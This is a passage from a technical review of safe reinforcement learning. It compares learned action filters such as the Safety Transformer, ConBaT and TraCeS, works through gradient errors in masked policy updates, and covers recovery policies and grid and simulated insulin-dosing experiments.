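Behaviour cloning on safe trajectories is the closest of these to Fiorino's approach. Only it and the full Constrained Decision Transformer stayed within the limit on all five tasks, but its return was lower than the transformer's on every task and about half as high on one. A cloned policy must learn its skill from the safe recordings, whereas an agent behind a filter can learn it from the reward. Staying within the limit is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because "safe" meant a total cost of at most 10. Each recording could therefore contain several violations, and the cloned policy averaged about four per run.

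The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies trajectory stitching as the central limitation of Decision Transformers. If one recording goes from the depot to the market and another from the market to the hospital, the model may fail to combine them into a trip from the depot to the hospital. Q-learning can combine them because it passes values back from step to step, so a Q-learning agent behind a filter could learn the trip if the filter allows it.

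### Changing an unsafe action

*ConBaT* (Control Barrier Transformer; Meng, Vemprala and colleagues, 2023) needs only one label per demonstration, which records whether it stayed safe or ended in an unsafe state. It first trains a transformer to imitate the safe demonstrations, then freezes this network and adds two critics. The critic $C$ scores the current state, with positive values for safe states and negative values for unsafe ones, like a control barrier function. The critic $C_f$ predicts the next state's score from the current state and a proposed action.

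Every state in a safe demonstration counts as safe. In a demonstration that ends in a crash, only the last state counts as unsafe and the early part counts as safe. The stretch just before the crash gets no label, since nobody has recorded when the crash became unavoidable. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{class}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\bigl[m - C(s_t)\bigr]_+ + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\bigl[m + C(s_t)\bigr]_+\\
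L_{\text{smooth}} &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-\alpha)\,C(s_t) - C(s_{t+1})\bigr]_+\\
L_{\text{next}} &= \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|C_f(s_t,a_t) - C(s_{t+1})\bigr|
\end{aligned}$$

Here $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, $m$ is a small margin, and $\alpha$ sets how fast a score may fall. The first loss separates safe states from unsafe ones, and the third makes the two critics agree. The second trains the scores of the unlabelled states. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a positive score can fall by 10% per step without penalty. The score has to become negative on the way to a crash, which always incurs a penalty, but the penalty is smaller if the score has already declined over the preceding steps. The critic therefore learns to lower the score before the crash, which provides a warning. In one simulated run, the score fell for about 20 steps before the car could no longer avoid a collision.

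At run time, the imitation policy proposes an action $\hat{a}_t$. If $C_f$ predicts a negative score, the program looks for a small change that removes the danger:

$$\Delta a^* = \arg\min_{\Delta a}\; \lambda\,\lVert \Delta a \rVert + \bigl[-C_f(s_t,\, \hat{a}_t + \Delta a)\bigr]_+$$

It uses gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the action in the direction that most reduces this sum. For a car, it might turn the steering wheel a little further at each step until the predicted score is no longer negative. This method suits continuous actions, whereas the Safety Transformer scores a fixed list of actions. But the search can get stuck before it finds a safe action, and the critic can be wrong about unfamiliar states.

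Meng and colleagues trained a simulated racing car on 1,000 demonstrations from one track. The imitation policy alone crashed in all 128 test runs, while their method, ConBaT, never crashed. ConBaT also completed every run on a second track without further training, but crashed in 62% of runs on a third. In a simulated office, it crashed less often than any of the imitation, reinforcement learning and control methods they tried. They could also change what counted as unsafe by retraining only the critics. When they labelled driving straight as unsafe, the car took curved paths even along straight corridors.

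However, ConBaT can't learn from safe demonstrations alone. If no state is labelled unsafe, a critic that gives every state the score $m$ brings all three losses to zero and never corrects anything. In the racing experiment, the crash rate was 100% without unsafe demonstrations, the same as for the imitation policy, and 5.5% with 5% of the available unsafe demonstrations. The Safety Transformer avoids this trivial solution because its scores must sum to one, so raising the score of a demonstrated action lowers the others.

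### Verdicts on whole trajectories

Limits that depend on the past, such as a cap on the total risk of a trip, are called non-Markovian. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) includes a task in which a robot may not spend more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a zone.

Low and Kumar learn such limits from trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. A recurrent network reads the trajectory step by step and keeps a summary $h_t$ of what came before. At each step, it outputs a probability that the step is safe, and the trajectory's predicted probability of being safe is the product:

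$$P(\text{safe}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} P(\psi_t = 1 \mid s_t, h_t, a_t).$$

Here $\psi_t = 1$ means that step $t$ is safe. If one step has a probability of only 0.05 of being safe, the product for the whole trajectory is at most 0.05, so the network can fit an "unsafe" label by giving just one step a low probability. The logarithm of the product is a sum over steps, so a reinforcement learning algorithm can treat it much like an ordinary cost.

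The training data came from an agent that learned each task without any constraint. Low and Kumar kept about 400,000 of its trajectories per task and used a script to label them according to the true rule. The resulting classifiers were 97–99% accurate. At one minute per trajectory, a person would need more than three years of full-time work to label the data for a single task, so labelling at this scale requires either a program that can apply the rule or many people.

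The agents trained with these classifiers reached good returns while approaching or meeting the target of 90% safe trajectories. In three of the tasks, they did better than agents whose policies didn't receive the summary $h_t$. Fiorino's insulin agent doesn't receive its filter's history either.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) reduces the number of labels. Its network estimates the probability $p_t$ that a trajectory has not yet broken the constraint by step $t$. The violation credit of a step is the ratio $p_t / p_{t-1}$. If the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.19, the ratio is 0.2, and the step probably contributed to the violation. If the probability then stays at 0.19, later steps have a ratio of 1 and get no blame. This method assumes that a violation can't be undone, which is true of a crash or an overspent budget.

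The negative logarithm of each ratio serves as the step's cost, about 1.6 in this example. These costs add up to $-\log \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted probability that the whole trajectory is acceptable. To make at least a share $d$ of trajectories acceptable, TraCeS requires

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log \hat{p}\,\bigr] \le -\log d.$$

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so this condition ensures that the average of $\hat{p}$ is at least $d$. With $d = 0.9$, the condition limits the expected total cost to at most 0.105. The guarantee applies to the network's predictions, so it depends on their accuracy.

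During training, TraCeS selects the agent's trajectories with the most uncertain estimated costs for labelling. Low and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated robot tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25. The final policies had an average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks, compared with five tasks for policies trained using a simpler network that estimated the costs and the limit directly. TraCeS used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled trajectories per task, excluding pretraining data. With 1,000, it still met the limit on average in all 12 tasks, though often with lower rewards.

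Most of these trajectories had more than one label, because a script checked every 5 or 20 steps whether the limit had been broken so far. When Low and colleagues gave each of 5,000 trajectories only a final label, average costs exceeded the limit in two of four tasks, and in one of them were twice the limit. They also trained a simulated robot on 100 trajectories that a person had labelled by watching whether the robot fell over. It stayed upright in two thirds of test runs, compared with half for the better of two other methods.

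Neither method prevents harm while the agent learns. Low and Kumar's classifier needs existing unsafe trajectories, and TraCeS produces more of them during training.

### Written rules and separate risk detectors

If someone can write the safety rule, a transformer can learn it without cost labels. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from a temporal formula such as $G(\neg \textit{bomb})$, "never enter a bomb cell". A program turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a trajectory and accepts it if it obeys the rule. During training, the transformer generates trajectories, and a differentiable version of the automaton estimates the probability $P_\phi$ that they comply. The training loss is

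$$L = \alpha\,(-\log P_\phi) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{data}},$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the recorded trajectories, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the rule. A Decision Transformer predicts actions but not states, so it also needs a learned model of where each action leads.

On a small grid, an ordinary Decision Transformer entered a bomb cell in every test run. When trained with the safety rule, it never entered one, but it reached the goal in only half the runs. Training with a formula that also required reaching the goal made every run safe and successful. The Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states and rewards as well as actions, improved much less. Its share of runs ending in a bomb cell fell from 65% to 47% with the safety rule and stayed at 65% with the combined formula. Because the rule affects only training, the trained model can still break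 it. A shield built from the same formula would block the fatal moves, but it would need a model of the environment.

In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a robot policy on demonstrations and add a separate detector that checks its actions for risk at run time. The policy proposes a short sequence of movements and predicts images of the outcome. The detector, a small network called Safe-Guard, estimates the risk from the camera views, the robot's state, the planned movements and the predicted images. If the risk is too high, the robot retreats a little and plans again. Safe-Guard doesn't change the policy, and it also worked with another policy after being retrained. It resembles Fiorino's filter, but it assesses one plan at a time and is added after the policy has finished learning.

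Safe-Guard learns from failures that researchers caused deliberately. Their program altered expert movements, for example by lowering the gripper into the table or opening it slightly so that the object slipped, and recorded what happened. This produced 25,434 labelled examples, 7,392 of them hazardous. In simulation, Safe-Guard reduced the share of 400 trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8% without lowering task success. In a smaller test, rejecting the same share of plans at random had little effect, so the improvement came mainly from which plans Safe-Guard rejected. On tasks missing from its training data, it reduced hazards less, from 29.8% to 17.3%.

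### Learning without failures

The designs require different information about safety:

| Design | What someone must supply about safety | Output | Unsafe training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Nothing beyond the reward | An action | Not needed |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | A cost for every step, also at run time | An action | Yes, to cover a range of costs |
| ConBaT | One label per demonstration | An action, corrected if necessary | Yes, but few |
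| Low and Kumar | Labels on trajectories | A safety probability for each step | Yes |
| TraCeS | Labels on trajectories or their beginnings | A cost for each step | Yes |
| Ansarifard and colleagues | A temporal formula | An action | Not needed |
| WAtcher | Labels on short movements | A risk score for each plan | Yes |
| Safety Transformer | A selection of safe trajectories | A score for each available action | Not needed |

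The Safety Transformer is the only one of these models that learns a safety limit without a written rule, a cost function or labelled failures. A hospital could train it on records of good care, without causing failures to collect data.

A model that learns only from expert demonstrations has no direct evidence of what failure looks like, so it can't tell a dangerous action from a safe one that nobody demonstrated. It may also miss dangers that closely resemble safe behaviour. Shan and colleagues compared Safe-Guard with a score that needs no failure data. The score detected 39% of hazards and raised false alarms on 11% of safe plans, while Safe-Guard detected 92% with false alarms on 8%. Many of the hazards were small changes to expert movements, which probably made them hard to recognise as unusual.

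This comparison may be too pessimistic for Fiorino's grid, which has only five actions, so the demonstrators could try nearly all the safe ones. It is more worrying for insulin, where a dangerous dose may be just one level above a recorded dose. Including a few failures in the training data might help a great deal. In the simulated office, ConBaT did better than all but one of the other methods after training on 21 crashes, and better than all of them with 106. Many hospitals already have records of patients whose glucose fell too low, so they could supply examples of failure without causing new harm, but Fiorino's method leaves these records out.

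## Training an agent behind the filter

Once the Safety Transformer is ready, the agent learns its task by ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can take only the actions the filter permits. The learning algorithm has to account for this restriction, or the agent may learn to prefer the worse of two safe actions.

### One training step

Fiorino uses the same loop for both of his agents. At each step $t$, the program:

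1. gives the history $H_t$ to the Safety Transformer, which returns a safety score for every action;
2. collects the actions that score above the threshold in the permitted set $A_t$;
3. samples an action $a_t$ from $A_t$ according to the agent's policy $\pi_\theta$, a neural network with parameters $\theta$;
4. carries out the action and observes the reward and the new state;
5. stores the old state, the log-probability of the action and the reward;
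6. adds the new state to the history, along with the dose in the insulin task.

The grid agent learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient algorithm. After each episode, the program computes the return $G_t$ that followed each action and changes $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, called the score, is the direction that makes an action more probable. Actions that precede high returns therefore become more probable, and the others become less so.

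The insulin agent uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). Its network has a second output, the critic, which estimates the expected return from the current state. PPO weights each score by the advantage, roughly the actual return minus the critic's estimate, so an action gains probability only if it turned out better than expected. PPO also limits how far the policy can move before the agent collects new data. Both algorithms are on-policy, meaning they learn from actions sampled from the current policy.

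### When the filter permits nothing

At Fiorino's thresholds, at least one action always passes the filter. A stricter threshold could leave no permitted actions, and his program would then end the episode. Ending the episode is harmless in a simulator, where the next one starts with a new patient, but a real patient would still be connected to the pump, and someone would have to decide what it delivers next. Fiorino suggests that human intervention may be necessary in such cases.

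Ending the episode also affects what the agent learns. The insulin agent earns up to 0.8 points per step while glucose is in range, so it loses future reward when an episode ends early and would learn to avoid situations that lead to this. An agent that loses a point per step would learn to seek those situations out, because it loses fewer points when the episode ends early.

Filters with formal guarantees avoid the problem because, like the water tank's shield, they plan ahead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent behind such a filter never runs out of approved actions if it starts with at least one. Some model-based filters also store the last safe sequence of actions they found and follow it whenever they can't find a new one.

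An empty set can also cause a programming error. The policy network outputs a number called a logit for each action, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual way to mask an action, which is to replace its logit with a huge negative number such as $-10^8$. If a program does this to every action, all the logits are equal, and the agent picks a blocked action at random. Fiorino's program prevents this by checking for an empty set first.

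### The gradient of a masked policy

Let $Z$ be the total probability that the policy gives to the permitted actions:

$$Z(s) = \sum_{b \in A_t} \pi_\theta(b \mid s).$$

Masking sets the probability of every blocked action to zero and divides the rest by $Z$. The agent therefore samples from the masked policy $\pi'_\theta(a \mid s) = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)/Z(s)$, whose score is

$$\nabla \log \pi'_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \nabla \log Z(s).$$

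Huang and Ontañón prove that REINFORCE with this score follows the true policy gradient of the masked policy. The mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, so the masked probabilities remain differentiable. Their masks depend on the current state and the Safety Transformer's on the history, but the proof still works if we treat the history as part of the state, because the filter doesn't change with $\theta$.

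Suppose a program samples from the masked policy but computes the score from the unmasked one. On average, the update in a given state is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\bigl[G\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\bigl[G\, \nabla \log \pi'_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[G]\, \nabla \log Z(s).$$

The last term is an error equal to the expected return times $\nabla \log Z$. When returns are positive, it shifts probability from blocked actions to permitted ones. It also changes the agent's preferences among the permitted actions.

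For example, an insulin agent chooses between a low, a medium and a high dose, and the filter blocks the high one. The low dose gives a return of 10 and the medium dose gives 11. The agent's only parameters are three logits, one for each dose.

| | Low | Medium | High (blocked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked probability | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Masked probability | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correct update to the logit | −0.19 | +0.19 | 0 |
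| Error term | +1.54 | +0.51 | −2.05 |
| Update with the unmasked score | +1.35 | +0.70 | −2.05 |

The correct update makes the medium dose, which is the better one, more probable. With the unmasked score, the low dose's logit rises almost twice as much as the medium dose's, so the agent moves towards the worse dose. The error term raises each permitted action's logit in proportion to the action's current probability, which favours the actions the agent already takes most often. The error fades as the policy's probability of choosing blocked actions falls, but by then the agent may hardly ever try the medium dose. With negative returns, the error changes sign and makes the policy favour the blocked actions, although this can't be seen in the agent's behaviour while the mask is in place.

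Subtracting a number $b$, called a baseline, from every return can remove the error. The correct part of the update stays the same on average, while the error becomes $(\mathbb{E}[G] - b)\,\nabla \log Z$. This is zero when $b$ equals the expected return, which is 10.25 here. A baseline of 10 is close enough to give updates of −0.15, +0.20 and −0.05, which again favour the medium dose.

Fiorino's pseudocode doesn't make clear which score his agents use. The action comes from the policy restricted to the permitted set, but the stored quantity is $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, which literally means the unmasked log-probability but could be shorthand for the masked one. On the literal reading, the grid agent would have the full error, because it has no baseline. Any such error didn't stop it from learning the shortest route.

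The insulin agent's critic couldn't cancel the error exactly, however well trained, because it receives only the latest glucose reading, while $Z$ depends on the permitted set and therefore on the whole history. An exact baseline would have to estimate the expected return for that history.

### The same mistake in PPO

PPO compares the updated policy with the one that collected the data by dividing the two probabilities of the action taken. If this ratio rises above about 1.2 for an action with a positive advantage, or falls below about 0.8 for one with a negative advantage, PPO stops pushing it any further. For a masked policy, the correct ratio is

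$$\frac{\pi'_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi'_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} \cdot \frac{Z_{\text{old}}(s)}{Z_{\text{new}}(s)}.$$

Suppose an update changes the probabilities of the low, medium and high doses from 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 to 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04. The agent's behaviour stays the same, because the mask removes the high dose and the low dose is still three times as likely as the medium one. The correct ratio is therefore 1, but the unmasked ratio is 1.2, so PPO would stop making the medium dose more probable before the agent's behaviour had changed.

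A program could also store the masked log-probability and later recompute only the unmasked one. The ratio of the unmasked probability to the masked one would then equal $Z$ before any update. If $Z$ is below 0.8, PPO ignores every action with a negative advantage, so the agent at first learns only from actions that turned out better than expected.

Huang and Ontañón tested masked sampling with unmasked updates in a simple strategy game, where PPO agents had to select a worker and harvest resources. This mistake mostly slowed learning in the game. Agents needed 12% of the training time to reach the target return on the smallest map, compared with 9% for correct masking, and 49% on the largest, compared with 18%. Their policies also changed much more from one update to the next. They ended up collecting about as much as the correctly masked agents, and about 50% more on the smallest map.

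Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the mistake by using the masked policy throughout PPO's objective. They also learn their mask, although a person must write the rules for when each action is allowed. A network learns to recognise the facts these rules refer to, such as which digits a picture of a Sudoku grid already contains. To calculate the masked ratio, a program needs the set of actions that were permitted when the agent acted. Fiorino's list of stored data doesn't include this set, but a program could recover it by passing the history through the unchanged transformer again.

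### Replacing or correcting an action

A filter can also let the agent choose freely and step in afterwards. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. Action replacement substitutes a permitted action for a blocked one, either at random or by a fixed rule, while action projection substitutes the permitted action closest to the agent's choice. In the dose example, these methods lead to different behaviour even though the policy and the permitted set are the same:

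| Method | If the policy favours the high dose | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The agent can't choose it | 75% | 25% |
| Random replacement | The program picks a permitted dose at random | 70% | 30% |
| Projection | The program gives the nearest permitted dose | 60% | 40% |
| Fixed replacement | The program always gives the low dose | 80% | 20% |

Masking keeps the agent's relative preferences among the permitted actions. Random replacement makes the agent explore more evenly. Projection concentrates exploration on the edge of the permitted set, where a small error in a learned filter is most likely to let an unsafe action through.

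The choice depends partly on the type of action. Masking is easy with a short list of actions because the filter can check each one, but a steering angle can take infinitely many values. Krasowski and colleagues mask continuous actions by rescaling them. If the steering range is −30° to 30° and the safe range is −10° to 10°, then when the agent chooses 15°, the mask changes it to 5°. Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre, so if every angle from −10° to 30° were safe, the agent could still use only −10° to 10°.

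Projection is the usual choice for continuous actions. It needs a measure of distance between actions, which exists for insulin doses but is not obvious for moves on a grid. Replacement works with both continuous and discrete actions. The Safety Transformer scores a fixed list of actions, so masking suits it, and a continuous action would first have to be divided into levels.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on two control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and adding a penalty for triggering the filter improved performance further. These results are limited evidence against masking with a list of actions like Fiorino's, because both tasks involved keeping a system steady and the continuous mask had to satisfy the equal-centre condition.

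### Which action to store

With masking, the agent takes the action it chooses. When the filter replaces or projects an action, the program can store either the proposed action or the executed one in the transition. An on-policy algorithm should store the proposed action, along with the reward and next state that followed, so that the filter is treated as part of the environment.

Storing the executed action instead would distort an on-policy update. With projection, the agent in the example gives the medium dose 40% of the time, although its policy chooses that dose only 20% of the time. REINFORCE without a baseline would count the medium dose's good results twice as often as it should and make the dose more probable even if it were no better than the low one.

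Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn from actions that another policy chose, so they can store the executed action. But behind a filter, the maximum in the Q-learning update must cover only permitted actions, because the agent can't correct its estimates for blocked actions by trying them. Fiorino describes his framework as independent of the learning algorithm. This is true of how the agent picks an action, but a Q-learning program would also have to save the permitted set for each next state.

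Storing proposals also has a drawback. If the filter turns every high dose into a medium one, proposing a high dose earns the same reward as proposing a medium one, so the agent doesn't learn to stop proposing high doses. Many designers therefore add a penalty for proposals that the filter changes.

### Penalties with and without a filter

A penalty could also replace a mask, but it becomes less effective as the number of bad actions grows. Huang and Ontañón compared the two in their strategy game. On the smallest map, agents with the best penalty matched the masked agents' return of 40. On every larger map, masked agents still reached 40, but no penalty produced an average return above 1. Large penalties were especially harmful because they discouraged exploration.

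*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason why agents learn poorly without a mask. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then descend. The action "descend" is useless in the corridor, so each update there makes it less probable. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the action also becomes less probable at the staircase, which the agent hasn't reached yet. By the time the agent arrives, it hardly ever tries to descend.

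They prove a bound on this effect for a policy whose logits are linear in a fixed set of features $\phi(s)$. If there are $n$ actions and all start out equally probable, then after $T$ updates without a visit to the staircase $s^*$,

$$\pi_T(\text{descend} \mid s^*) \le \frac{1}{n}\, e^{-K_T}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \eta\; \phi(s^*)^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[c_k(s)\,\phi(s)\bigr].$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $c_k(s)$ measures how strongly update $k$ suppresses the action in a visited state $s$, and the product with $\phi(s^*)$ measures how similar the staircase looks to the visited states. The bound requires that some valid action is always better than "descend" in the visited states, and that the staircase's features overlap with theirs. If every update has a similar effect, the bound on the action's probability shrinks exponentially.

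The effect also appeared in deep networks. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability that unmasked agents would descend at a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, until the agents had reached staircases often enough to relearn the action. Agents with a mask kept the probability between about 0.5 and 1. The unmasked agents almost caught up, with a final return of 43.9 compared with 45.6 for masked agents.

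In the paper, an action counts as valid only if it is both possible and safe, so the result also applies to unsafe actions. A large insulin dose is dangerous most of the time but necessary after a large meal. An agent that learns from penalties alone may become too reluctant to give that dose and undertreat the patient after meals. A mask avoids this because training doesn't lower the agent's preference for blocked actions.

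A filter can also be combined with a penalty. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained PPO agents to fly a simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight. Their filter used a model of the quadrotor to find the smallest correction to each action that would keep it within limits on position, speed and tilt. They filtered the actions during training, subtracted $\alpha$ times the squared size of each correction from the reward, and started every episode from a state the filter could keep safe. The allowed area was 5% smaller than the figure of eight, so an agent that followed the path perfectly would break the limits.

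The table shows average returns out of a possible 250, excluding penalties.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, small penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

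When the filter was on during testing, agents that had also trained with it performed slightly better than those that hadn't. The others kept choosing actions that would have broken the limits, and the filter's constant corrections made their flight jerky. The main benefit was in training, where violations almost disappeared. The remaining violations occurred because the filter was set to relax the limits slightly when it couldn't satisfy them.

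Agents trained with filtered actions and safe starts needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200 than agents trained without any of the changes. But each step took about five times as long to compute with all three changes, so reaching that return in this simulator would take about twice as long overall. The smaller number of steps would matter more on a real drone, where every step takes time and risks damage.

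Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real drone with policies trained in a more detailed simulation. Training with the filter and $\alpha = 1$ raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1 out of 375. An agent trained with only a penalty for violations reached 311.7, so most of the improvement in flight didn't require a filter during training. That agent broke the limits on 14.3% of its training steps, compared with 6.3% for the filtered agent, though both figures varied widely between runs.

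### Handing over to a fallback policy

A robot that is about to fall may need a second or two of careful balancing rather than a single corrected action, so some systems hand control to a separate recovery policy until the robot is stable. Some of the recorded actions then come from the recovery policy, which the agent is not training.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, show how to learn from such recordings without bias. The agent acts inside a safe region, and a fixed recovery policy acts outside it. The gradient of the expected return under this mixture is

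$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\, G \sum_t m_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Bigr],$$

where $G$ is the return of the whole trajectory, including the recovery steps, and $m_t$ is 1 when the agent acts and 0 when the recovery policy does. The proof takes one step. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's action probabilities, the recovery policy's and the environment's. Its logarithm is a sum, and only the agent's terms depend on $\theta$, so the others vanish when one takes the gradient. The agent thus learns that an action led to a costly recovery, but gets neither credit nor blame for the recovery policy's own choices.

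The same rule applies to masking when the filter permits only one action. That action then has a masked probability of 1 whatever the policy's parameters are, so its score is zero and the step adds nothing to the sum.

The usual way to learn from another policy's data is importance sampling, which weights each action by how much more probable it is under the agent's policy than under the other policy. This fails if the recovery policy always gives the same continuous action in a given state, because it then has no probability density to divide by. Even with a random recovery policy, Daneshmand and colleagues found that the variance of the weighted gradient could be up to 13 orders of magnitude larger.

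They tested their method, SafeExplorer, on three simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and the Unitree Go1, a model of a commercial robot dog. For comparison, they adapted Recovery RL, an earlier method that records the agent's proposed action whenever the recovery policy acts. They also tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which have no recovery policy and instead train the agent to keep falls within a set limit. The table gives the average number of falls during training over ten runs.

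| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Recovery RL, adapted | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer earned more reward than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on all three robots, though it wasn't the safest method on every robot. On the Ant, it fell about as often as CPO and earned 2.3 times the reward.

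The corrected gradient only partly explains these results. SafeExplorer also calculates better targets for the critic during recoveries and trains the agent to imitate the recovery policy when a recovery succeeds. With only the corrected gradient, the HalfCheetah earned less reward than with any other version of the method, including one that treated the recovery policy's actions as the agent's own. With that uncorrected version, however, the robots fell 3.4 to 11 times as often as with the full SafeExplorer, depending on the robot. On the Ant, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, imitating only successful recoveries made the largest difference.

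The recovery policies also had to learn from their own falls. When those are counted, the reduction in falls compared with PPO shrinks from 255-fold to 21-fold on the HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on the Ant, and from 21-fold to about 3-fold on the Go1. In a test with a two-legged walker, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone.

When a filter like Fiorino's permits no actions, switching to a recovery policy would be better than ending the episode. In insulin dosing, this policy might be a cautious standard treatment that continues until the filter permits some doses again. Someone would still have to design or train the policy, which requires knowledge that safe recordings may not contain.

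### Taking the filter away

Correct masking gives blocked actions no direct gradient. In the dose example, the high dose's logit stays the same whatever the returns are. If the filter always blocks that dose at low glucose, the dose's unmasked probability in those states depends on the network's starting values and on what the network learns in other states, so the agent might well give the high dose if the filter were removed.

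When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average return fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents tried to select a nonexistent unit about 150 times per game, out of at most 200 actions. These mistakes only wasted time in the game, but in medical treatment a single invalid action could harm a patient.

The drop was much larger in Craftax, where the masked agents of Zabounidis and colleagues had a return of 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. The researchers recovered most of the lost return by also training the network to predict which actions are valid, giving more weight to predictions that would change the agent's behaviour. The return was 43.2 when these predictions replaced the true mask, and the extra training also raised the return with the true mask to 48.8. An agent behind a Safety Transformer could learn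 to predict the permitted sets in the same way, but it would also learn the filter's errors.

Penalising corrections can also prepare an agent to run without its filter, if the penalty is large enough. In the quadrotor experiment, removing the filter cut the return of agents trained with $\alpha = 1$ from 214.1 to 31.2, while agents trained with $\alpha = 10$ did equally well with and without it. But all the agents sometimes broke the limits without the filter.

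With masking, the agent never proposes a blocked action, so there is no correction to penalise. A designer could instead add a small multiple of $\log Z$ to the training objective, which would make blocked actions less probable in the unmasked policy. This might again suppress useful actions, because it lowers the probability of blocked actions through the same shared parameters.

SafeExplorer's agents learned some of this by imitating successful recoveries. Without the recovery policy, the Ant fell 90 times in testing, compared with 939 for an agent trained by PPO alone. However, the Go1 earned less reward without its recovery policy, and Daneshmand and colleagues recommend keeping the recovery policy permanently.

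Fiorino tested his trained insulin policy without the filter, and it still kept glucose in the safe range almost all the time. It may have learned to do this from something other than masking. Its reward penalised unsafe readings, and the filter did not prevent all of them, so the agent could learn from the penalties. The agent also sees only the latest reading, so what it learns about a dose when the filter permits it affects how it acts at the same reading when the filter would block that dose.

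The program may have used unmasked log-probabilities. If so, the resulting error in the gradient would have made the blocked doses less probable early in training, because most rewards in the insulin task are positive and a new critic probably underestimates them at first. The agent would then have learned to avoid those doses because of the error.

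## The grid navigation and insulin dosing experiments

Fiorino tested the Safety Transformer on a small deterministic grid and on a simulated diabetes patient. In both cases, he first had an agent choose at random among the actions the filter permitted, then trained a learning agent with the filter in place.

### Crossing the grid

The agent starts in the top left corner of a 5-by-5 grid and has to reach the bottom right corner in as few steps as possible. Two traps stay in place, and a third moves through three cells on a fixed schedule. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, enters a trap or has taken 24 steps. The shortest possible route takes eight moves, four down and four across, so an agent on that route can't wait for the moving trap to pass.

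The filter learned from 325 different recordings of 25 steps each, none of which enters a trap. Only four end at the goal and none follows a shortest route, because the demonstrators were aiming for coverage rather than trying to reach the goal.

In the first test, the agent chose among the permitted actions with equal probability at every step. It entered no trap in 50,000 runs totaling 798,051 steps. If each run had a probability $p$ of ending in a trap, the chance of no failures in 50,000 independent runs would be $(1-p)^{50{,}000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.00006. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 0.006% per run, or one run in 16,700.

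The bound applies only to an agent that picks permitted actions at random, on this grid and for runs of similar length. (Fiorino says he drew the lengths evenly from 3 to 24 steps, which would average 13.5, but the actual average was 15.96, so the runs were probably longer than he describes.) A learning agent visits different situations. With four permitted actions at each step, a random agent follows any particular eight-move route about once in $4^8 = 65{,}536$ runs, so the expected number of such runs among the 50,000 is less than one. A trained agent follows the same route in nearly every episode, so it would repeatedly encounter any filter mistake on that route, even one that the random test could easily miss.

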